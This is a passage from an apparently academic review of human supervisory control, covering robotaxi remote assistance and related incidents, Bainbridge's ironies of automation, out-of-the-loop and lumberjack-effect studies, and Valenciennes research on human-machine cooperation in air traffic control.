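One reply is that vehicles and plants do contain nested control loops, as in Lefkowitz's distillation column. Wilson and colleagues accept this kind of case. They reproduce a drawing by Sheridan in which a loop of sensors and actuators extends to a human operator, and they call it a real human-in-the-loop system. They also accept that there is a loop when people correct a model's output so that it learns, but they note that this loop is for training, not oversight. Their criticism therefore does not apply to supervisory control in Sheridan's strict sense.

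Even a decision system may have a control loop at another level. If a bank counts its defaults every quarter and tightens its lending criteria when there are too many, the people who set the criteria are in a slow control loop, although they never see an individual application. The loop is defective because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The employee who signs the refusals is outside this loop, although the bank would probably name that employee if asked whether there was a human in the loop.

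### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ people in distant offices to help when a driverless car gets into difficulty. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these people do. The replies describe in unusual detail who decides what. They came from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

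Most of the companies rely on the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving in J3016, SAE's standard vocabulary for driving automation. Remote assistance is information or advice that a remotely located person gives to a vehicle in driverless operation, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators. Remote driving is performing part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, including braking and steering. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary based on the standard, adds that the remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed.

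The distinction between assistance and driving only partly follows the levels of decision. The dynamic driving task consists of the operational and tactical functions, while remote assistance can include the strategic function of giving the vehicle revised goals, as BSI (2023), the British standards body, notes. But an agent who suggests passing a parked truck on the left is contributing to a tactical decision. Her suggestion still counts as assistance because the vehicle may reject it. The standard therefore separates the two roles by authority as well as by level.

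Waymo and Tesla divide the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Passenger | Passenger, but a remote operator can change it |
| Way round an obstruction | Vehicle, which can request a path from an agent and reject it | Vehicle, but a remote operator can change its path |
| Steering | Vehicle | Vehicle, with a remote operator as a last resort at up to 10 mph |

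In its letter, Waymo describes one tool that comes close to remote driving. An agent could prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road. Waymo wrote that nobody had used it outside training.

The other companies describe roles similar to that of a Waymo agent, but they differ in who makes the proposal. When a Motional car meets an ambiguous situation, it stops and sends the agent a plan, which she can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can also approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. This resembles approval in Hobbs and Li's sense, but only for the manoeuvre, and the vehicle may still decline to carry out a plan the agent has approved.

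The staffing confirms that these people are out of the operational loop. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. They don't watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, a free agent answers it and then returns to the pool. Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

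It is less clear whether a Waymo agent is in the tactical loop. If she returns to the pool before the car has acted on her answer, she doesn't see the result, much like the employee who signs the bank's refusals. In that case she supplies information to a loop that the car closes. Waymo logs every interaction, and team leaders coach agents monthly using samples of their work, so she gets feedback, but weeks later.

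### A wrong answer and three low-speed crashes

An agent outside the control loop can still determine what a car does. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

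The agent helped with only one of the four stages, analysing the situation. The car selected the manoeuvre and carried it out, so her role was formally advisory. But once she had answered "No", there was no reason for the car to keep waiting. The level of this decision alone does not show how much influence she had over it. One also has to know the stage at which she contributed and what the car does with each possible answer.

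Senator Markey's office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report based on the companies' replies, uses the incident to question their assurance that a vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is reasonable, although the assurance probably holds for some advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and refuse to drive into a cyclist. But it cannot easily check advice it requested because its own reading of the scene was uncertain, which is when it most needs the advice to be right.

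Tesla's remote operators have made mistakes in a different loop, that of driving the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026 an operator who was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston crossed a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. The crash reports cover only crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often interventions end in a crash, because all seven companies declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

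The crashes and the school bus incident call for different remedies. A remote driver needs a fast connection. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so it makes sense for Tesla to limit the speed and let operators take control only when the car is stationary. Better cameras might help too. None of this would have corrected the agent's answer about the bus, which was given while the car was stationary. A clearer question or a second opinion might have, but neither would do much to help a remote driver avoid a stump she can't see.

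The companies' delays range from about 100 milliseconds each way at May Mobility to 300 from the car to the agent at Motional. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its centres in the Philippines, which employ about half of its agents. Senator Markey's office treats the longer delay as a danger, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance unsafe. Another tenth of a second would matter to someone steering the car, but it is unlikely to matter much to an agent who takes several seconds to study a scene.

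Remote assistance carries its own risk because it relies on the car to ask for help. The engineer Philip Koopman, in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, says the danger is a vehicle that should call for help but doesn't, because it is "driving confused without realizing it". Frequent calls, he says, need not be a safety problem. Zoox says in its letter that its remote staff are not "in the loop" until the vehicle sends a request, so they would not be involved in such a case. One remedy would be to have people watch the cars continuously, but that would change their job from assistance to driving. The British definition of remote driving in BSI's vocabulary includes monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention, so a person who is on the operational loop in this way counts as a driver even if she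 never touches the controls.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, regards the argument over labels as a distraction and asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is the right question for a regulator, but answering it requires knowing which loops the assistant is in, because that determines what to test. Testing reaction time would reveal little about an assistant who answers questions. A remote driver depends on the connection, which a test of judgement would reveal little about.

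### Being effectively in a loop

A person can be formally part of a loop and still be unable to affect what it does. To affect it, she needs information, time, authority and ability suited to that loop, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another.

The human needs to know the state of whatever she is deciding on and the results of her last decision. The operator in Houston had full control of the steering, but Tesla described the stump as hidden. Zoox's remote staff can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up. They can also see its planned next move, which someone would need to know to judge a manoeuvre before it starts.

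How quickly a human must respond to take part in a loop depends on how fast the loop runs. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent became involved after the collision, when she called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Even with a perfect view of the street, she could not have joined the braking loop, because the collision was over before anyone could have answered a request. Several seconds are enough to choose a way round a parked truck, and a change of destination can usually wait a minute.

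A person has authority when her decision takes effect. A robotaxi passenger may see an obstruction long before the car reaches it and know a better way round, but she is outside the tactical loop because she has no authority over the manoeuvre. Remote agents have partial authority, since the vehicle can reject a path they suggest. The extent of their authority depends on how often vehicles reject these suggestions, which the companies have not published.

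Ability is the hardest of the four to verify. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and certifies them separately for each type of request, which at least recognises that a person may be competent at one kind of decision and not at another. In the school bus incident, the agent had authority and apparently had time, because the car was stopped. Either she could not see the bus well enough or she misjudged what she saw, and a certificate cannot show which. Ability also depends on what a person was doing beforehand. A driver who takes back the wheel after an hour of automated driving regains authority at once but may still be working out where the other cars are.

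## What people lose by deciding only at the upper levels

Supervisory control keeps a person at the upper levels partly so that she can correct the machine below her and take over if it fails. A long-standing objection is that leaving the lower levels to a machine makes her worse at both, and so less able to help on the rare occasions when someone has to step in.

People who decide only at the upper levels could lose skills they no longer use. If they make no decisions about a process, they may not build up a picture of its state, and their attention fades when little happens. When they do step in, they need time to understand the situation before they can act.

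### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) described all four mechanisms in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper on process plants with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of these is taking over after a fault, which is harder than the routine work the machine does.

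Bainbridge's example of a manual skill is moving a process from one steady output to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly in very few actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the output starts to swing after the operator takes over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own corrections. They probably took over because of a fault, and handling one takes more skill than usual.

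People also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves when they don't use it, and they acquire it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", because later generations of operators would never have controlled the process by hand.

An operator in control of a plant also remembers her own predictions and decisions about it, which are more informative than the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle a failure that develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if such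 a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Bainbridge cited studies from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal until the controller reaches its limit, and by then the process may be beyond control.

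Bainbridge went further and called monitoring "an impossible task". A computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, there is little reason to rely on the operator's judgement here.

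Bainbridge's argument applies less widely than it seems to, because comparing a result with an aim is often much easier than achieving the aim. The supervisor in Valenciennes, for example, can see that the cell is falling behind its target without recomputing the routing of every product. The argument does hold where a decision has no simple test, or where the result arrives too late to be useful.

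Her paper reviews other people's findings and contains no new experiments. The evidence on manual skill compares experienced operators with inexperienced ones, which suggests how much skill an operator could lose but not how quickly.

### Decisions after a machine fails

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Endsley and Kiris, deals with the second mechanism. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored knowledge, and kept varying degrees of control over the decisions. When the expert system failed, participants who had lost touch with the task were slower to decide for themselves. These delays went with low situation awareness. Situation awareness is, roughly, knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next, and it depended heavily on how much control participants had kept. Endsley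 and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people think less about a problem because they only read an answer instead of having to produce one.

Navigation is strategic in Michon's scheme, so the people in whom Endsley and Kiris found a loss of awareness had handed over an upper-level decision. Marquez and Cummings, whose study appears in the review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, also found this loss when they compared paths that operators chose themselves with paths that the machine proposed. Operators performed better with the machine's paths, but their awareness was significantly lower. Both results suggest that people lose track of whatever they have stopped deciding, at any level of the hierarchy.

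People may lose less if they keep one part of a decision. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi Automated Human Machine System Performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster in their monitoring with this arrangement than with full automation.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that a measure tended to rise as the machine did more.

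| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while it worked but made performance worse when it failed. Wickens and his co-authors call this the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder. The correlations show how consistently performance changed with the degree of automation, but not how much it changed, because the ranking was based only on whether differences were statistically significant.

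Results differ a good deal between individual experiments. Endsley and Kiris's experiment contributes −0.84 both for awareness and for performance after the breakdown. A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), used a dynamic control task, in which the situation keeps changing while the participant works. It contributes +0.60 for awareness and almost zero for performance after the breakdown.

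According to the meta-analysis, the danger is greatest at the point where a machine goes from helping people analyse a situation to selecting the action. Among the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured that performance. The correlation is therefore a reason to suspect that the boundary matters, but a poor measure of how much.

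A larger and more recent experiment compared automation on both sides of the same boundary. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. Their main task was to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and send one of them 1,000 feet higher. For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student worked out which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. The software missed six of 30 conflicts in each group.

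Higher automation made the students slower to step in. Those whose software normally resolved the conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to deal with the ones it missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed that appears in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the 5-nautical-mile minimum separation. But they resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the other group, with no significant difference, and they raised fewer false alarms.

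Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how tired, busy and engaged they were and how much they trusted the automation. Students resolved more of the conflicts the automation missed when their trust was above their own average, the opposite of what we would expect if vigilance fades because people trust a machine too much. The group's earlier study found that responses slowed as trust rose, so the evidence is inconsistent. Students missed more of these conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose. The automation missed one conflict in five, which gave the students a good reason to stay alert, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens after months without a failure.

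Experiments this short cannot test the loss of skill, and most of the participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students who had only just learned the task. The dissertation *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* varied the share of time that 30 people spent under automation. This share had little effect on awareness and performance compared with the degree of automation. But the dissertation only covered time within a test session, while Bainbridge was concerned with the loss of skill over a career.

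### Drivers who take back control

In 2018, Merat's working group reviewed the claim that automation compromises drivers' responses to critical events. The group wrote that this claim was common but "currently without concrete evidence". Two of its members had run a small experiment on the question in 2015.

In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson tested 16 drivers aged 19 to 26 on a desktop simulator. In each trial, the driver followed another car along the middle lane of a motorway at 67 mph. After 30 seconds, the driver either kept driving for another minute, or the car drove itself while the driver watched the road or read aloud from a tablet. The car in front then moved aside and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead. If the automation was on, it switched off at that moment with a beep.

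After automated driving, drivers took longer to start steering around the stationary vehicle and then swerved harder than they did after driving by hand, even when they had been watching the road. Nobody hit the vehicle. A minute is too short for a skill to decay or for attention to fade much, so the delay probably comes from the fourth mechanism, the time it takes to get back into the task. Louw and colleagues concluded that the most important factor was whether the driver had been physically controlling the car.

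The experiment also tried to compare two levels of decision. In some trials drivers could pass the vehicle on either side, and Louw and colleagues counted this as an operational task. In the others the vehicle's colour determined the side, which they counted as tactical because the driver had to apply a rule. The rule made no significant difference to how well drivers resumed control, with or without automation beforehand.

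That result doesn't show that the level is unimportant. Choosing a lane sets the goal for steering, so it is a tactical decision in both kinds of trial, and arguably more the driver's own when no rule dictates it. When free to choose, drivers followed the car in front 96% of the time, so the choice can't have been very demanding. The trials without a rule also always came first, so practice may have hidden any extra difficulty in the later ones. Most importantly, the trials differed in the decision drivers faced after the takeover, while the automated car made all the operational decisions before it in every trial.

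Evidence on attention during longer drives is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road markedly more often under partial automation, but they describe the literature overall as inconsistent. Some studies also found no difference in workload between partially automated and manual driving.

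### The nuclear control room

The most important evidence against the lumberjack effect comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which studied licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have lowered it. The effect would also have reduced the workload of crews with more support and made them cope worse with a failure, but neither change appeared.

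The rise in awareness seems to have been substantial. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, previewed what appears to be the same experiment and reported a partial eta squared of 0.30. The degree of automation therefore accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

They also re-examined the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis whose participants were not students, and found little support for the predicted effects. In the experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no significant effect on any of the six measures. But this was the only one of the four that measured performance after a breakdown, so the other three are not evidence against a loss of performance at that point. Their doubts had been growing for some time. *Apostasy in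 Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists simulator experiments going back to 1997.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. Their most serious objection was that a valve in the plant failed to close, while the software that supported the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as software that suggests a wrong step. A working system that helps people manage faults might well improve how they deal with a stuck valve.

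They also criticize the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues add that the study didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure, and that with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The small sample weakens the findings of no effect, but it can't explain the increase in awareness that the study found.

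In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

Part of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish a fault in the process, while the machine still works, from a fault in the machine itself. The nuclear experiment is evidence that more automation need not harm a supervisor's response to a process fault. It doesn't show how the crews would have coped if the software had given them a wrong instruction, which is closer to what Griffiths and colleagues tested.

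Expertise is another likely difference. Licensed operators come to a simulator with years of training, which a short period of automation doesn't erase. A student who has just learned a task has only what she picks up during the session, so she loses more from anything that makes her less active. This would explain why the loss appears in laboratories and not in the control room. It would not refute Bainbridge, who expected experienced operators to cope as long as their old skills lasted. Testing her prediction would require operators who had learned the job on an automated plant.

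### From degree to level

Most of these experiments varied how much of a single task a machine did, or the stage at which it helped. In supervisory control, the person instead keeps an upper level of decision and gives a lower one to the machine. The table assigns each decision to a level according to what the decision sets an aim for.

| Experiment | What varied | Level of the decision handed over | What went wrong |
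|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | How much control people kept over a navigation task | Strategic | The expert system failed |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Whether software highlighted conflicts or resolved them | Tactical | The software missed conflicts |
| Louw and colleagues | Who drove during the previous minute, and whether the driver watched | Operational | The automation switched off near an obstacle |
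| Jamieson and Skraaning | How much of a procedure the software supported | Mostly operational | A valve in the plant failed |

None of these studies compared people who decided only at an upper level with people who made the same upper decisions and the lower ones too, so their results bear on levels only by inference. When a supervisor gives up a level completely, the machine carries out all four stages of every decision at that level, which is the highest degree of automation. There is therefore reason to expect her to be slow when she has to make one of those decisions herself. A supervisor in Valenciennes who always sends the mobile robots to points on a map will probably need a moment to orient herself when she picks up the joystick.

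A person who hands over the lower decisions may also get worse at the upper ones she keeps, depending partly on whether the lower ones gave her information she can't get elsewhere. For example, a driver who no longer feels the road through the wheel may decide to overtake on ice if the car compensates for it without alerting her. Haptic shared control can give some of this information back. In the factory cell, however, the supervisor would learn little about the production plan from routing each product herself, and she gets most of the information she needs from the performance indicators.

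Giving up the lower level of decision also frees a person's attention, which could make them better at the upper one. Bainbridge reports a 1981 experiment in which Johannsen and Rouse asked pilots how deeply they had planned. In an aircraft emergency, pilots planned more when the autopilot was on, presumably because they no longer had to fly by hand. In abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, they planned less, perhaps because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. Ephrath and Young also found mixed results that year. Manual control worked better with a single control loop, but the autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulator. These experiments used old autopilots, but they come closer than the later ones to testing how work at the lower level affects decisions at the upper one. They suggest that the effect depends on how busy the person is and what the machine is handling.

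The same reasoning may apply to the nuclear crews. If the software did some of the work of stepping through a procedure, the crews had more time to think about the plant, which could have raised their awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning did not design their experiment to test this explanation.

The 2014 meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in selecting actions if they may have to take over. But a supervisor selects actions only at her own level, so a designer could claim to have followed this advice while leaving her nothing to select at the level where she would have to take over. The advice is useful only if it specifies which decisions she may have to take back.

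A direct test would have two groups make the same upper-level decisions, with only one group also making the lower-level ones. Researchers would compare the quality of the groups' upper-level decisions, first while the machine worked properly and later while it gradually malfunctioned. To measure loss of skill, the test would have to run for months.

For now, practice is a sensible precaution against the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or using simulators where that wasn't possible. Operators may welcome the practice. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. Operators need the most practice where it seems least necessary, because a machine that rarely fails gives them almost no experience of taking over. But practice maintains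 only skill and general knowledge, so an operator who practised yesterday still has to find out what the process is doing today before she can safely take control.

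## Cooperation in action, in planning and about cooperation itself

When a person takes over from a machine, the machine usually holds most of the information she needs. Since the late 1980s, French engineers and psychologists, many of them at the University of Valenciennes, have tried to design machines that share this information in time and make the person's work easier in other ways. They treat the person and the machine as cooperating agents and draw much of their account of cooperation from research on how people work together.

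### Managing interference

Most of this work uses a definition of cooperation by the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc. *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*, by Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, quotes the 1996 version in full. Under this definition, two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Each must also try to manage that interference to make their separate activities, or any common task, easier.

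Interference can be helpful as well as harmful. An air traffic controller who sends a plane lower may remove a conflict (aircraft on course to pass too close to each other) that her colleague was about to resolve, or create a new one for him. The agents don't need a common goal. Controllers in neighbouring sectors each look after their own traffic, but they can interfere with each other whenever a plane crosses the boundary.

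The second condition is hard for a machine to meet. Hoc conceded that the symmetry of his definition "can be only partly satisfied", and in supervisory control often only the human meets the condition. In the Valenciennes factory cell, the products respond when the supervisor weakens a robot's field, but nothing in their software is meant to make her work easier. A machine can therefore carry out a supervisor's orders without cooperating with her in Hoc's sense.

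### Hoc's three levels

Most of the French experiments deal with air traffic control, where each sector of French airspace already has two controllers working at different levels of decision. The planning controller works at the strategic level. She coordinates with neighbouring sectors, looks for conflicts well ahead and tries to keep her colleague's workload steady. The radar controller works at the tactical level and resolves conflicts by telling pilots to change heading or altitude.

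*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) summarizes the three levels of cooperation that Hoc distinguished. Cooperation in action deals with interference in the short term, as it arises. For example, the planning controller notices that two planes will conflict and underlines both symbols on the radar screen, so that her colleague sees the problem before giving either pilot an instruction that would make it worse.

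Cooperation in planning produces a shared objective, a shared plan and a division of the work. Before a busy half hour, the controllers might agree that a machine will handle the simple conflicts and the radar controller the difficult ones. This prevents both from giving orders about the same plane, but the conflicts still have to be resolved.

Meta-cooperation makes the other two levels easier by giving the partners a common code and a model of themselves and each other. In one Valenciennes experiment, planning controllers could underline a plane's destination in green if it had to descend and in red if there was a problem with the descent. The marks help only if the radar controller knows what the colours mean. Rauffet notes that meta-cooperation relies on longer experience of cooperation, although training can partly replace that experience. In the same experiment, one pair who had never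 worked together cooperated smoothly because both knew what their roles involved.

In Rauffet's summary, dividing the work is part of planning. A later framework with a separate layer for cooperation uses "meta-cooperation" more broadly, to include agreeing on who does what.

Hoc's levels classify how partners cooperate, not the level of the decisions they make, so all of them can occur at a single strategic, tactical or operational level. For example, two managers making strategic decisions about a factory's production plan might notice that both have counted the same stock (action), split the remaining products between them (planning) and agree on what "in stock" means from now on (meta-cooperation).

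Researchers have also used Hoc's framework outside air traffic control. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* applies it to automation in cars and contrasts it with earlier models such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale.

### Know-how-to-cooperate

Someone can be very good at a job but bad at working with others. In *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* (1998), Patrick Millot and Marie-Pierre Lemoine, who later published as Pacaux-Lemoine, applied this observation to the design of machines that support decisions. To do so cooperatively, they required a machine to have enough know-how to solve problems by itself, know-how-to-cooperate, and a suitable organisation that includes both human and machine.

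Know-how is the ability to do the task, such as detecting a conflict between planes, working out a new heading and sending the instruction. In *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, Millot and Vanderhaegen divide know-how-to-cooperate into two parts. An agent has to detect and manage interference between its goals and its partner's, which calls for coordination. It also has to make the partner's goals easier to reach, which they associate with generous behaviour. A program has know-how but little know-how-to-cooperate if it resolves a conflict correctly by turning a plane into the path the controller was keeping free for another.

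Rauffet also distinguishes an internal side, the ability to build a model of the partner and infer their intentions, from an external side, the ability to observe the partner and communicate. A machine may have one without the other. For instance, software might estimate a controller's workload fairly accurately but have no way of showing her why it has taken over a conflict from her.

Millot and Vanderhaegen add a "need to cooperate", which depends on whether the agent has spare capacity and the knowledge the task requires, and on how motivated it is, including how much it trusts its partner. In the air traffic experiments, deciding when a controller needed help turned out to be a separate task.

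### Above the machine or beside it

Millot described two structures for cooperation. In the vertical structure, the operator makes all the decisions and acts on the process, and can ask a machine below her for advice. In the horizontal structure, the machine can also act on the process, so tasks can go to either of them. (Pacaux-Lemoine and Itoh use the same two words for stages and levels, which is a different distinction.)

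*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes two ways for a machine to advise an operator. It can help her find a solution herself, which maintains her knowledge of the process but may take too long in an emergency. Or it can propose a solution, which is faster, but if she disagrees, she has to find out quickly whether she or the machine is wrong. The machine therefore needs an interface that explains its reasoning.

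The vertical and horizontal structures both divide the work within one level of decision, and neither is quite supervisory control. The machine can't act in the vertical structure, although it is below the operator, and in the horizontal structure it can act but isn't below the operator.

The horizontal structure, however, creates a higher-level decision, because somebody has to decide who handles which task. Millot and Vanderhaegen therefore place a task allocator at the strategic level, above a human and a machine that are both at the tactical level. This agrees with the goal criterion, since the allocation limits which conflicts each of them may resolve. Whoever controls the allocator is supervising, even if she also handles half the tasks.

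### Sharing conflicts with a machine

The Valenciennes group tested the horizontal structure on SPECTRA, a simulated air traffic control workplace with an expert system called SAINTEX. SAINTEX could detect conflicts by projecting the planes' paths forward, but it could only resolve conflicts between two planes in level flight, by turning one aside and later returning it to its original course. The platform marked these simple conflicts as shareable.

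Lemoine and colleagues report an experiment with nine qualified controllers. After two hours of training, each handled traffic of 40 to 50 planes an hour, with about 20 conflicts, under three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the explicit mode, the controller was initially responsible for every conflict, but could transfer shareable ones to SAINTEX and take them back. In the implicit mode, a computer estimated the demands on the controller and transferred a shareable conflict to SAINTEX whenever those demands exceeded a maximum. The controller could not reverse these transfers.

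In NASA's Task Load Index (TLX) questionnaire, eight of the nine controllers rated their workload highest when they worked without help. Four of these eight found the implicit mode the least demanding, and the other four the explicit mode. With SAINTEX, planes used less fuel relative to the theoretical minimum for their routes and had fewer near misses per conflict.

Millot and Vanderhaegen give figures for 15 controllers, nine of them experts, and 54 conflicts. They counted how many conflicts the controller detected among those left to her, and how many of the detected conflicts she handled correctly.

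| | No help | Explicit: controller allocates | Implicit: computer allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Handled correctly, of those detected | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| Both detected and handled correctly | 73% | 85% | 92% |

The machine could take only simple conflicts, so those left to the controllers were probably harder on average than before. The improvement in these figures therefore did not come just from removing easy conflicts from the count. Practice is a more plausible alternative explanation. If the controllers did the sessions in the order Lemoine and colleagues list them (no help, explicit, implicit), they would have known the simulator best in the implicit condition, which had the best results, even though each session used different traffic.

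Controllers disliked the implicit mode because they couldn't change an allocation when SAINTEX had a poor solution. The explicit mode let them do so but added to their work. Lemoine and colleagues explain that the controller had to work at both the tactical level, resolving conflicts as a radar controller does, and the strategic level, predicting and allocating them as a planning controller does. Controllers had the least time to decide which conflicts to hand over when traffic was heavy and they most needed the help.

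Looking ahead was also difficult in both modes. A controller might take on a shareable conflict while she had time, and then face a difficult one that only she could resolve. By then she could no longer hand the first conflict to the machine, because the deadline for SAINTEX's solution had passed.

### Giving the allocation to a second person

The second version of SPECTRA assigned the two jobs to different people. The radar controller shared conflicts with SAINTEX, and the planning controller decided whether the radar controller or SAINTEX would get each one. The planning controller had an aid called PLAF, which forecast the next 30 minutes of traffic and marked periods when the radar controller would be overloaded.

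PLAF treated the radar controller's work as a scheduling problem. Each task had an earliest start, a deadline, a duration and a marker showing whether SAINTEX could do it. Suppose the controller has to resolve two conflicts between 10:00 and 10:06, and each needs four minutes of his attention. He has six minutes for eight minutes of work, so the tasks must overlap. If SAINTEX can handle one of them, PLAF gives it that task.

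Three pairs of controllers tested the arrangement over three weeks at a control centre in eastern France. They handled about 60 planes an hour in a sector that combined nine real ones. Each pair worked under three conditions: without help, with the planning controller allocating conflicts herself, and with PLAF making allocations that she could correct. Lemoine and colleagues varied the order of the conditions between pairs, and the partners also swapped roles.

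The first results came from questionnaires, so they concern acceptance more than safety. All the radar controllers preferred to have the planning controller allocate conflicts, because she had more information, received it earlier and perhaps had more time. They left about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX, although they kept checking its work. The second SPECTRA is one of the few experiments in which people at two levels of decision shared work with a machine, but three pairs are too few to show that the separation improved performance.

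The controllers were less impressed with SAINTEX itself. It did not account for the weather, military zones or the behaviour of pilots, and its solutions made flights take longer and burn more fuel. Planning controllers wanted to change when it sent an order or which strategy it used, but they could only accept or refuse the whole solution.

### The common work space

The new workstations also removed some of the ways controllers normally keep track of each other. In an ordinary control room, the two controllers share one board of paper strips showing the planes' flight plans, and each hears what the other says on the radio or telephone. In the experiment, each controller had a separate electronic board, and orders to pilots went through the screen. Controllers had to search the strips for information they would otherwise have overheard.

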